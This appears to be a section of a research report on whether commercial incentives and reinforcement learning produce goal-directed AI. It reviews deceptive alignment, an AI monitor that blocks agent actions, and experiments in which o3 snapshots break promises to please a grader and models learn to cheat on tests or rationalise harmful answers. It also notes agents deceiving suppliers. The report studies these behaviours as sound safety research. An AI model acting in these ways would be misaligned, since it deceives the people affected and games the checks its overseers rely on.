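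The definition deliberately does not require an agentic planner to maximise expected utility, have long-term objectives, or keep the same objectives in all circumstances. It may plan only once someone gives it a task, and have no goals between tasks. This last point matters to a company selling agents, because a system that kept pursuing a task after the customer dropped it would be a worse product. The firm with the new accounting software, for example, wants a system that works hard on the migration today and stops tomorrow if the firm changes its mind.

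Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems with both properties:

- They are useful. In a complicated and unfamiliar situation, with few chances for trial and error, it helps a great deal to predict what your actions will lead to and choose accordingly. Selling a product and running a scientific experiment are both like this.
- They may be the cheapest thing to build. Even if a task doesn't need planning, the most efficient way to automate it may be to train a general planner and then adapt it to the task.
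- They may arise as a by-product when developers train sophisticated systems for something else.

Carlsmith illustrates the second reason with tables. If the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, this reason applies even if customers only want their accounts moved, whereas the simple version of the argument assumed that they must want goal-directedness for its own sake. It also means that a customer's preference for a less goal-directed product may have little effect if such products cost much more to make.

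He puts most weight on usefulness, and says he would be substantially comforted if planning and strategic awareness turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people want done. He lists several reasons they might not be. Tasks such as translation and classifying proteins don't seem to require either. Specialised systems may need less of both. Developers may avoid systems that look dangerous, or that might deserve moral concern.

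Carlsmith also thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task needs. He notes that self-driving cars in 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though someone might have guessed that they would need it to drive themselves. This is a useful warning against assuming that an AI system needs the same abilities as a human to do a task. It is less reassuring about today's agents, because their underlying models learn from huge amounts of text about people, companies and computers, and Carlsmith observed that this kind of training is badly suited to keeping a system ignorant of its situation.

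Carlsmith's most interesting case is an automated chief executive made of four systems. One generates plans, and another predicts how each plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks it into smaller tasks for other systems. None of the four has the goal of raising earnings within the law, but together they plan strategically to do that. A human could take over one of the parts, such as the legal and ethical check. Carlsmith thinks this might be a valuable safeguard, but he expects pressure to remove the human as the other parts get faster.

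### Selling services instead

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew a more hopeful conclusion from arrangements like this. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI companies produce services that each perform some kind of task, and that this can continue all the way to superhuman ability. One service translates, another designs engines, another looks for flaws in the designs. Since developing new services is itself a service, the collection can grow until it covers everything a general-purpose agent could do. Some of the services will be agents with bounded jobs.

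Drexler finds it difficult to see what a buyer would gain from a single agent with a broad goal of its own. It would need all the abilities that the services already provide, as well as a utility function that somehow covered everything its owner wanted. He also doesn't think that combining many goal-seeking parts automatically makes one large goal-seeker. A city of shopkeepers, for example, doesn't maximise a single utility function. Carlsmith's example of a chief executive shows that the parts can add up to an agent if someone designs them to, but Drexler claims that buyers can get what they want without designing them that way.

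He also thinks competition gives companies and governments surprisingly little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines. A cyberattack might require a response within milliseconds, which software can provide. But people can choose between strategies at their own pace, with superhuman systems supplying excellent options and explaining the drawbacks and risks of each.

Amdahl's law supports him, at least at first. Suppose a project takes 100 days, one of which the managers spend deciding what it should achieve. Automating that decision would save 1% of the time, while automating the other 99 days of work could save nearly all of it. So a company should automate the work long before it automates the choice of goal. But if AI shrinks the 99 days to one, the managers' day becomes half of the total, and a rival that automates the decision too can move twice as fast. How soon this matters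 depends on how often a project needs a new decision about its aims. If it needs only one a year, almost no company will mind spending a day on it.

Some customers want what Drexler thinks has little value. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the industry's move from tools towards agents that take very general instructions. It quotes the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, who imagined telling an AI to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. A person with money and no ideas would get little from a menu of services, because they want someone else to choose what to sell. OpenAI's five-stage scheme for AI development puts agents that act for several days at stage three and systems that can function as whole organisations at stage five.

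Drexler thinks that someone will probably build general agents eventually unless others prevent it. He names money-maximisers as an example of agents with open-ended goals that would present "particularly difficult problems". His forecast is mainly about the order in which different systems arrive. If bounded services come first, people will have superhuman help in dealing with the agents that come later.

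### An AI that only explains

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants developers to aim for AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part of it generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by working out what those theories imply. The answers are probabilities that reflect how uncertain the system is about which theory is right.

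A forecast can influence the events it describes. If an AI announced that a candidate was certain to win an election, some voters might stay at home. Bengio and colleagues propose that the AI should predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist, or has no effect on anything else, so that its answers can't become a covert way of steering events.

Scientist AI could also answer part of Gwern's argument about learning. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system can use its probabilities to design good experiments without a reinforcement learning agent. In the melting-point example, the system would calculate that a test at 500 degrees is the most informative, a technician would run it, and the laboratory would still need only ten tests. That seems right where the valuable choice is what to measure next. The approach helps less with the robot arm, which needs thousands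 of small attempts, too many for a technician to approve one at a time.

Under the proposal, a Scientist AI could also estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability is above a limit that people have set. Suppose the firm with 200 steps used one to check every step, and it referred only ten of them to an employee. At three minutes each, the human checks would take half an hour instead of ten hours. The customer would keep most of the agent's speed and much of the protection that human checks provide.

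Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, and hope to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to take a safer path. They don't claim that the market will choose Scientist AI by itself. Awkwardly, a guardrail might also increase demand for agents. It would make them less likely to embarrass their owners and so easier to sell, including to customers who would otherwise have bought a tool.

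### Side effects and who pays for them

Grace objects that this incentive has a limit, and she expects the most profitable degree of goal-directedness to be short of the maximum. Buyers want a system that gets things done without causing trouble. If strong maximisers tend to wreck whatever their instructions leave out, as the argument for extinction assumes, weaker versions of the same problem should annoy customers long before anyone is in danger. Grace also observes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

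A toy model with invented numbers shows how this works. Let g be a system's degree of goal-directedness, from 0 for a pure tool to 1 for a maximiser. Suppose the benefit to the buyer is 8g and the damage the buyer suffers is 5g², so the damage starts small but grows faster than the benefit. The buyer's net gain is 8g − 5g². Its slope, 8 − 10g, is zero at g = 0.8, so the buyer will choose that level.

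If the system also harms other people, and counting them raises the total damage to 10g², the net gain for everybody is 8g − 10g². Its slope is 8 − 20g, so the best value of g falls to 0.4.

| g | Benefit | Damage to buyer | Buyer's net gain | Total damage | Everybody's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 10 | −2 |

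The buyer chooses less agency than a maximiser has, but twice as much as would be best for everybody. With these numbers, the harm to others cancels the buyer's entire gain. Grace likewise argues that the market will probably produce more agency than is good for society, but sees no reason to expect a very high degree of it.

The second half of that claim could easily fail. If developers cut the buyer's damage from 5g² to 4g², the slope of the buyer's net gain would become 8 − 8g, and the buyer would choose g = 1. With the harm to others unchanged, the combined net gain for everyone would then be 8 − 9 = −1. Safety work that protects only the customer could therefore lead buyers to choose the systems that worry Grace. The model also assumes that buyers can foresee the damage. If they can't, a system that works well for three years before causing a disaster would seem like a good purchase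 until then.

It is easy to find cases where agents harm people other than their owners. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and mention evidence of this from German petrol stations after 2017. Customers paid more, and the station owners had no reason to object. Similarly, the vending agents that deceived their suppliers harmed those suppliers rather than their owner.

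Competition can also lead people to choose agents that leave them all worse off. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people select the preferences of the agents that will bargain for them. Suppose a seller values a bicycle at $60 and a buyer values it at $100, so a sale creates $40 of value for them to split. Against a flexible opponent, each does better with an agent that refuses to accept less than $25 of it. If both choose such agents, there is no sale and neither gains anything.

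Some evidence suggests that the benefits and damage from AI agents rise together. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the AI model's output has no influence on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses between set paths, then decides which tools to use and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and the marketing of existing products. They found that each step up gives users more help and exposes people to more risk, and concluded that systems under partial human control offer a better balance. The review is reasonable evidence that benefits and risks both increase with autonomy, but it can't show which level of autonomy is best.

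Finally, the model assumes that the developer can set g. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disputes this. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that companies are making their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. But they think that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even if its makers would prefer a docile tool. If so, customers who wanted g = 0.8 might get something else. That depends on what training does inside a model, which can't be inferred from commercial incentives.

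### What developers have been selling

Developers already sell agents that do a job instead of advising on it. Hadfield and Koh describe two that OpenAI released in 2025. Operator, from January, uses a web browser as a person would, by typing, clicking and scrolling. Codex, from May, does multi-step software engineering tasks. Mitchell and colleagues list other companies' products that organise meetings or write personalised social media posts. We would expect developers to release such products if the commercial argument is right. The releases are weaker evidence that customers gain from handing over whole objectives, because a company may launch a product hoping for demand that doesn't exist yet.

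Sales of such products would also provide little evidence about how far their goals extend. An agent that spends an hour fixing software needs no plans beyond that hour. A system that ran a whole organisation, the last of OpenAI's five stages, would presumably need to continue a line of work for much longer and look for approaches nobody had suggested.

If Grace is right about buyers, a developer should hesitate to sell an agent that uses means nobody has approved. Suppose a company's tests show that a new model sometimes does this. If customers would suffer from it, the company has a reason to delay the release and give up sales, at least for a time.

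But by then the company has already built the model. Incentives that keep a model off the market don't necessarily stop a company from building it, or from running it internally to find out what it does. A dangerous system inside a laboratory may matter as much to an argument about extinction as one on sale.

So far, the market appears to reward agents that pursue a customer's objective through many steps, find some of their own means, and stop where the customer wants them to. In this report's terms, their behaviour is concerted within a task, and their means are open-ended only up to a limit. Such agents do more than follow fixed rules, as the tidying robot does, and are close to the sales director who opens new markets but stays within the limits of the job. The products on sale are not evidence that customers would pay extra for a system that pursued its objective by any effective means,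 or kept pursuing it after the job was over.

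## How training could produce goals, intended or not

Customers may want an agent that stops when its job is over, but developers can't write that directly into a modern AI system. They choose what to train it on and how to score it, and the training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network scores well. The network may end up with goals nobody asked for, or without the goals its developers think they gave it.

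Training a language model usually starts with imitation. The model sees the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A method called gradient descent then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This can teach the model much more than phrasing. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a physics professor answering a student's question. To predict a new answer well, a model has to work out roughly what the professor would think.

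Reinforcement learning comes next, often on tasks where a program can check success. For instance, when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, fixed rules rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between designated markers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the company avoided using a neural network as the judge on these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the same approach on long programming tasks. One system was rewarded only for verified completion of the task, and another was trained in 20,000 environments in parallel.

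### What one update strengthens

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an open model to fix bugs reported in real software. The model makes ten attempts at each problem. In each attempt, it can search and edit the files, run commands and submit its work. An attempt scores 1 if the final version passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise.

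Suppose a user reports that a calendar program leaves out 29 February in leap years. In one attempt, the model finds the function that handles dates, changes a line, runs the program and gets an error. It spends six steps reading an irrelevant file, then returns to the function, corrects the line and submits a fix that passes the tests.

Suppose three of the ten attempts pass. The training procedure compares each score with the average of the group:

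advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.5 and each failed one about −0.65. The procedure applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it. This makes all the model's steps in the successful attempts more likely, including the six wasted ones, and all its steps in the failed attempts less likely. Golubev and colleagues also penalize attempts that run past a certain number of steps, which should make long detours rarer over many updates. If all ten attempts had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

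This calculation doesn't take into account what the model was trying to do. As with the robot trained to tidy houses, the successful attempt scores 1 whether the model wanted a correct calendar, wanted the tests to pass, or just had good habits, such as opening the file named in an error message. The update strengthens whatever produced the successful steps. This kind of training favours behaviour that reaches a result, so it is a good candidate for supporting the missing premise that AI systems will care about outcomes, although we can't tell from the score alone whether they do.

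### Many habits or one general method

The usual argument that training will produce goals relies on the length and variety of the tasks:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns high scores.
2. Across many long and varied tasks, a general method of pursuing outcomes earns higher scores than a separate habit for each situation.
3. So enough training of this kind will tend to produce systems that use a general method of pursuing outcomes.

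Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Road to Wanting*, on the book's companion site, compares a driver who memorises turns with one who learns the street map. In a town with 100 addresses, there are 9,900 possible trips from one address to another. The first driver needs a list of turns for each trip, and a closed road makes every list that includes it useless. The second driver can use the map to plan any of the trips and find a way around the closed road.

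Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre observed over a century ago. The wasp dragged a cricket to her burrow, went in to inspect it, and came out to fetch the cricket. Forty times, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, and each time she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. A wasp from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares think that small steps toward planning like this one help an animal long before it can plan nearly as well as a human. Otherwise, they argue, mice would not have kept brains that use more energy than a spider's. By the same reasoning, training could produce goal pursuit gradually. But they acknowledge that the second wasp may only have had slightly less rigid reflexes.

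When Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something, they are describing its behaviour. Such an AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes (If Anyone Builds It, *Resources for Chapter 3*). They expect harder problems to require more of this behaviour. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might turn out to need only some simple drug discoveries, but a cure for ageing would probably take a persistent, strategic system (If Anyone Builds It, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*). They cite OpenAI's model o1, which showed this sort of drive in a computer security exercise even though it was trained to solve puzzles generally, not to hack.

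Soares goes further in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He claims that it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to start succeeding at long tasks without having more wants in this behavioural sense. For example, people don't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

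Critics of Soares object that this definition covers systems nobody needs to fear. A model might be very good at answering the question "How can I get X, given these obstacles?" If someone connects it to a computer that carries out its answers, the combined system will keep steering towards X. But if the user asks about Y instead, the system will steer towards Y just as well, so neither is a lasting goal of the model.

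The example of the drivers supports the critics. A driver who knows the map can get to any address, and learns which one from the passenger. Developers likewise train a model on thousands of tasks with different objectives and state each objective in the instructions, so a model that takes its objective from the instructions should score very well. The argument from varied tasks is therefore a good reason to expect a system to coordinate its behaviour within a task, using a fairly open-ended range of means, but a much weaker reason to expect it to bring one goal to every task.

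### An optimiser inside the network

A system with a goal of its own could also score well, if it did each task as a means to that goal. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training might produce such a system. Training is a search for networks that score well, and one network it finds might itself search for actions that serve some objective. That objective could differ from the one the developers scored. The case that worried Hubinger and his colleagues most is called deceptive alignment. In it, the network understands that it is in training and behaves well so that gradient descent won't alter its objective, then pursues that objective after it is deployed.

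They claimed only that this could happen, as Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Cohen and Hutter think it very unlikely in a network that learns by imitating people. They argue that because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, a system that did so and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, and that training pushes hard towards good imitation.

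Cohen and Hutter also answer several arguments that some part of an imitator would develop dangerous goals. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to. The part that makes those decisions would have the goal of predicting accurately, and might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that, in this part's experience, its choices would only ever have affected a computation. The simplest theory that fits that experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

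Another argument is that a network that imitates human planners must contain some ability to plan, and that this planning routine will find that taking control helps achieve its goals. But a planning routine has to be given a goal and a list of possible actions. For example, a network might work out how a person would buy computers by email in order to predict what that person will type next. Working out this plan would not lead to a purchase unless something also sent the emails.

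A deceptively aligned imitator would need one part that works out what a human would do and another that secretly has its own objective. During training, the second part would only approve the first part's answer. Cohen and Hutter remark that "a rock could do that", so gradient descent should repurpose the second part to improve the predictions.

These are good arguments about imitation, but developers also train models in other ways. Cohen and Hutter themselves distinguish imitators from reinforcement learners, which pick actions to get reward. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly reply in *If Anyone Builds It* that today's models learn to complete tasks as well as to predict. They add that prediction alone would eventually lead a model to steer the world, because running an experiment is often the best way to find out what will happen. That seems less convincing for the first stage of training,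 when the text is already fixed and the model can't run experiments.

Researchers have since found trained systems that pursue the wrong target. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from 2022 that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game, but learned to run to the right through the level instead. This confirms that a system can learn something its developers didn't intend, but not that it contains an optimiser. An agent would behave this way whether it searched for ways to get further right or simply had a habit of running right.

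### Task, score, or something further off

Suppose the tests for the calendar program check only the year 2028. Training could leave a model with at least three kinds of goal, and each gives it a different reason to work on the fault:

- *Pursuit of the task's objective.* The model corrects every leap year, because the user asked for a working calendar, and then stops.
- *Pursuit of the score.* The model does whatever it believes the grader will reward. If it knows about the tests, it may correct 2028 and nothing else.
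- *A goal that persists beyond the task.* The model wants something that the job is only a step towards, such as more computing power for itself, and acts for it in other jobs too.

All three would get full marks if the model didn't know which years the tests covered, so researchers have to look at what models do elsewhere.

Training improves performance on new tasks. Golubev and colleagues began with a model that solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set. It reached 20% after imitating 6,548 of its own successful attempts, and 39% after reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained a much smaller model on 3,606 tasks from another collection and raised its score on most of SWE-bench Verified from 47% to 62%. The models can't have done this by memorising solutions, since the test problems were different from the training problems.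 But both were reported software faults, and the models tackled them with much the same tools. A large stock of good programming habits could therefore explain the gains just as well as an interest in fixing the software could.

The score used in training also fails to match the intended task quite often. Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 programming tasks from three public collections, all of which had passed a basic check. They had an AI agent write plausible but wrong solutions and ran them through the scorer used in training. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong solution still earned full reward. On another 1,233, the tests required something missing from the task description. When the researchers strengthened the weak tests, their model appeared to solve fewer of the training tasks but did better on new ones.

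A loose test can reward a wrong solution even if the model is unaware of the test. To find out whether models pursue the score, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed would earn a high one. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set implied, for instance, that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. If a copy's choice depends on what it believes the grader rewards, the two copies should behave differently.

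The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's model o3:

| Snapshot | Promise broken when grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later snapshot might just have become more responsive to anything it had read. Højmark and colleagues checked this with 14 coding tests in which the documents described two parties with conflicting preferences about programming style. The model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, but its behaviour changed comparatively little when neither party was a grader. In a separate experiment, they measured how much beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in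 a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce pursuit of the score. It doesn't show how common this is in products, because the o3 snapshots came from a run without safety training. Højmark and colleagues also treat score-seeking as something a model may do in some kinds of situations but not others. Their test can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some further goal. If a model only wants a good score on its current task, its goal doesn't extend beyond that task, even if it will break a promise to get the score.

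Persistent goals are harder to test for. One way to start is to give a model some values and see whether they survive further training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model above. They trained it to follow five rules, including to avoid harm, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and be pro-American. The model had shown no sign of the last two preferences before, which made them easy to track. Afterwards, it almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies.

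Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking its rules. In one experiment, it earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps in the model without the earlier training in values. The model with that training reached 60% in the same number of steps and had caught up by 120. In another experiment, the model practised in programming environments that allowed cheating. On one test, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and models with the trained values also learned to cheat.

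Some of the values did survive. The trained models still cheated less than the original on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note when the model was told it would be scored by counting phrases like "grateful". These tasks were unlike the programming environments where cheating had been rewarded. But the pro-American preference often faded. In the experiment with harmful requests, the models with trained values also learned to make excuses. Before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% of the original model's, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, such as that a shiv is only a small weapon.

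The values therefore gave way where the new training pushed against them and lasted better elsewhere. This doesn't look like one overriding goal that the system protects. But gpt-oss-20b is a small model and may not understand its own training well enough to protect anything. And preferring a cheese when someone asks is very different from working towards an outcome between tasks and after they end.

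### Values tied to situations

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner helped to develop, would predict roughly this pattern. It describes values as many separate influences on decisions, each of which becomes active in certain situations. Reward strengthens whichever influences led to it. Someone who eats ice cream and enjoys it becomes more inclined to go where there is ice cream, without adopting a general plan to maximise pleasure. The calendar-fixing model might similarly acquire separate inclinations to rerun the tests after every edit and to write tidy code, with no single objective behind both.

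On this view, a system doesn't necessarily want what its training measured. A model can predict text extremely well without trying to make the world easier to predict. Defenders of the theory point out that when a language model is told it can influence its future training texts, it doesn't simply choose the most predictable ones. Similarly, water flows downhill but doesn't dig out lakebeds so that it can sink further.

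A related argument, which its author offers as low-confidence speculation, is that fixed overall goals may be unnatural for any intelligent system in the real world. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but it produced creatures with many separate values, such as fear, play and friendship. They hold each value for its own sake and give it more weight in some situations than in others. Such a creature would not want to replace its values with a single utility function. The author would refuse a pill that did this, and presumably many other people would too.

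One reply applies the self-repair argument to a very intelligent system with conflicting values. Another is that such a system might build a maximiser even if it never became one, by putting a capable planner in a loop that scores every plan against one fixed goal. That is possible in principle, but the danger would then come from what somebody later chooses to build rather than from what training produces.

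The o3 results are harder for shard theory to explain. The later snapshot behaved very differently when its beliefs about the grader changed, although the task stayed the same. A fixed habit of finishing coding tasks would have led both copies to break the promise equally often. Concern for the grader could count as one more learned influence under the theory, but it affected choices about honesty as well as programming style. If reinforcement learning makes one influence that broad, the difference between a collection of habits and a general goal matters less.

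### How many goals would fit the training

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect unintended goals because so many of them fit the same training. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine someone training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks, bright colours or, most likely, a mixture of such things. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a more intelligent AI with more control over its surroundings.

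*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies with the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives would fit this behaviour, including a plot to poison everyone, and perhaps most of them aren't generous. But nobody should suspect poison without specific evidence.

Carlsmith examined arguments of this type in a 2023 report on AI systems that behave well in training to gain power later. In 2024, Nora Belrose and Pope answered that the same kind of counting would also prove that neural networks can't learn. Most of the networks that fit a set of training examples would do badly on new examples, yet training usually finds one that does well. Training doesn't pick among possible goals at random, so their number is a poor guide by itself. Arguments from simplicity have a similar weakness. "Get a high score" is a short phrase in English,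 but whether training produces that goal depends on how easily gradient descent can build it into a network that has already learned a great deal from human text.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares make claims about what current training methods will produce, but the chapter with their main argument relies on parables and presents almost no research on trained models. The book's companion site lists real incidents, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and look more human than alien.

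They also reject the comparison with evolution, which can shape a brain only through the genes. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they think it works more like a person's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. They expect developers to mostly get what they train for.

The demand for evidence from actual training is reasonable, and the o3 experiment, published after their essay, partly meets it. The experiment supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect, because the model became more willing to act against what its developers wanted. But it was following the grader, whose judgments had shaped it throughout the run, rather than pursuing anything alien. If gradient descent controls a network as closely as Barnett and colleagues believe, it can also train the network to exploit every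 mistake in the scoring. Liu and colleagues found such mistakes in nearly a third of the tasks they checked.

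## How consistently current AI systems pursue goals

The o3 snapshots changed their behaviour to suit whatever they believed the grader rewarded. Other researchers have measured consistency more broadly, in three different senses. Some offer a model many pairs of outcomes and check whether a single ranking explains its choices. Some give it a goal and check how much of its ability it uses to pursue that goal. Others check whether it keeps to the goal over a long task despite pressure to do something else. A model can be consistent in one sense and not in another, as people can. Someone may hold firm, consistent views but never finish a book, or reliably finish every job without caring how it turns out.

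### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely the model was to choose each one. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, choosing at each step the pairs likely to be most informative.

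They then looked for a utility function that fitted these probabilities. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies a little from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the parrot has a mean utility of 1, property rights for AI have a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is 1/√1 = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the language model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

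Some patterns of choice don't fit any utility function of this kind. If a language model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 70% of the time, any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of these preferences. So Mazeika and colleagues fitted the function to some of a model's choices and tested how well it predicted others.

The predictions improved steadily with model size. Larger models were also more decisive, and the chance of a preference cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% in the largest. When the options included gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, the gambles' utilities in larger models were closer to the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings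 predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, and never less than 89%.

Someone who thinks, like Yudkowsky, that capable systems will look roughly coherent should expect this result. It is much weaker evidence that the pressure towards coherence made these models coherent, because nobody was exploiting them or penalising them for cyclic preferences. They may have learned consistency from consistent text. Hadfield and Koh review several studies that found language models behaving like expected utility maximisers, and point out that the models learn from economics textbooks. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have more similar utilities to one another, and suspect that this is because their training data overlaps.

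The experiments partly answer Ngo's complaint that nobody knows what a system's own preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear predictors on the numbers inside each network as it processed a single outcome. In larger models, these predicted the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So the network contains information about how it will rank an outcome before anyone offers it an alternative. It is much less clear whether that information affects the model's behaviour when it is working on a task rather than answering questions about which outcomes it prefers.

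The results also don't settle the dispute about Completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are complete, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. A model with Thornley's gap between the egg and the album could pick the egg half the time, with or without the extra dollar. The fitted function could reproduce these choices almost perfectly by giving the album a very large variance, which would record the gap as noise. Some models may well have no preference when they aren't forced to choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compared the principles that models state with their choices in detailed scenarios, excluded Claude from part of its analysis because Claude stayed neutral too often.

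### Whether the preferences stay the same

Averaging a model's answers over different versions of a question makes sense if the differences between the answers are noise. But if the model's preferences depend on how the question is asked, the average describes preferences that the model doesn't have in any conversation.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had models assess cover letters to reveal their cultural preferences. The preferences changed when the models compared letters instead of rating them one at a time, when the rating scale had a different number of points, and when the models had to give reasons. They also changed when the prompt gave the model the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The effect of role is weak evidence of inconsistency, since a manager and an applicant have good reason to read the same letter differently. But it is hard to attribute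 a preference to the model if it depends on the number of points on the scale.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) similarly found that models rank countries differently in different deployment settings. Mazeika and colleagues had presented the relative value of lives in different countries as a property of the model. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

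Some inconsistency remains even when the wording is fixed. Suppose a model chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time. If it has one ranking and makes the same kind of random mistake on every question, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time, because x and z are further apart than either is from y. A model that chooses x over z only 60% of the time would pass the test for cycles, but one ranking with random mistakes doesn't explain its choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this sort in every model and dataset it tested, including when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. It also found that several rankings predict the choices better than one.

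This doesn't flatly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, whose function can fit some of these violations because it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. A single ranking can also correctly predict which option is chosen nine times in ten and still be wrong about what produces the choices. John and David, for example, agree about most pairs of pizzas, so one ranking would predict most of their joint choices but miss the vetoes.

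In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) looked at amounts of money instead of rankings. They described a person to a model and asked what that person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $10 for a mug and $6 for a pen, a payment of $4 should make up for getting the pen instead of the mug. The models' answers departed from this so much that Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. The judgements were about somebody else's preferences, so they are better evidence about whether a model can represent a utility function than about whether it has one.

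It is also uncertain how much the fitted preferences guide a model's behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance with many paintings to choose from, but the test measured only what the models said they would do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle describes the result as a "utility-behavior gap".

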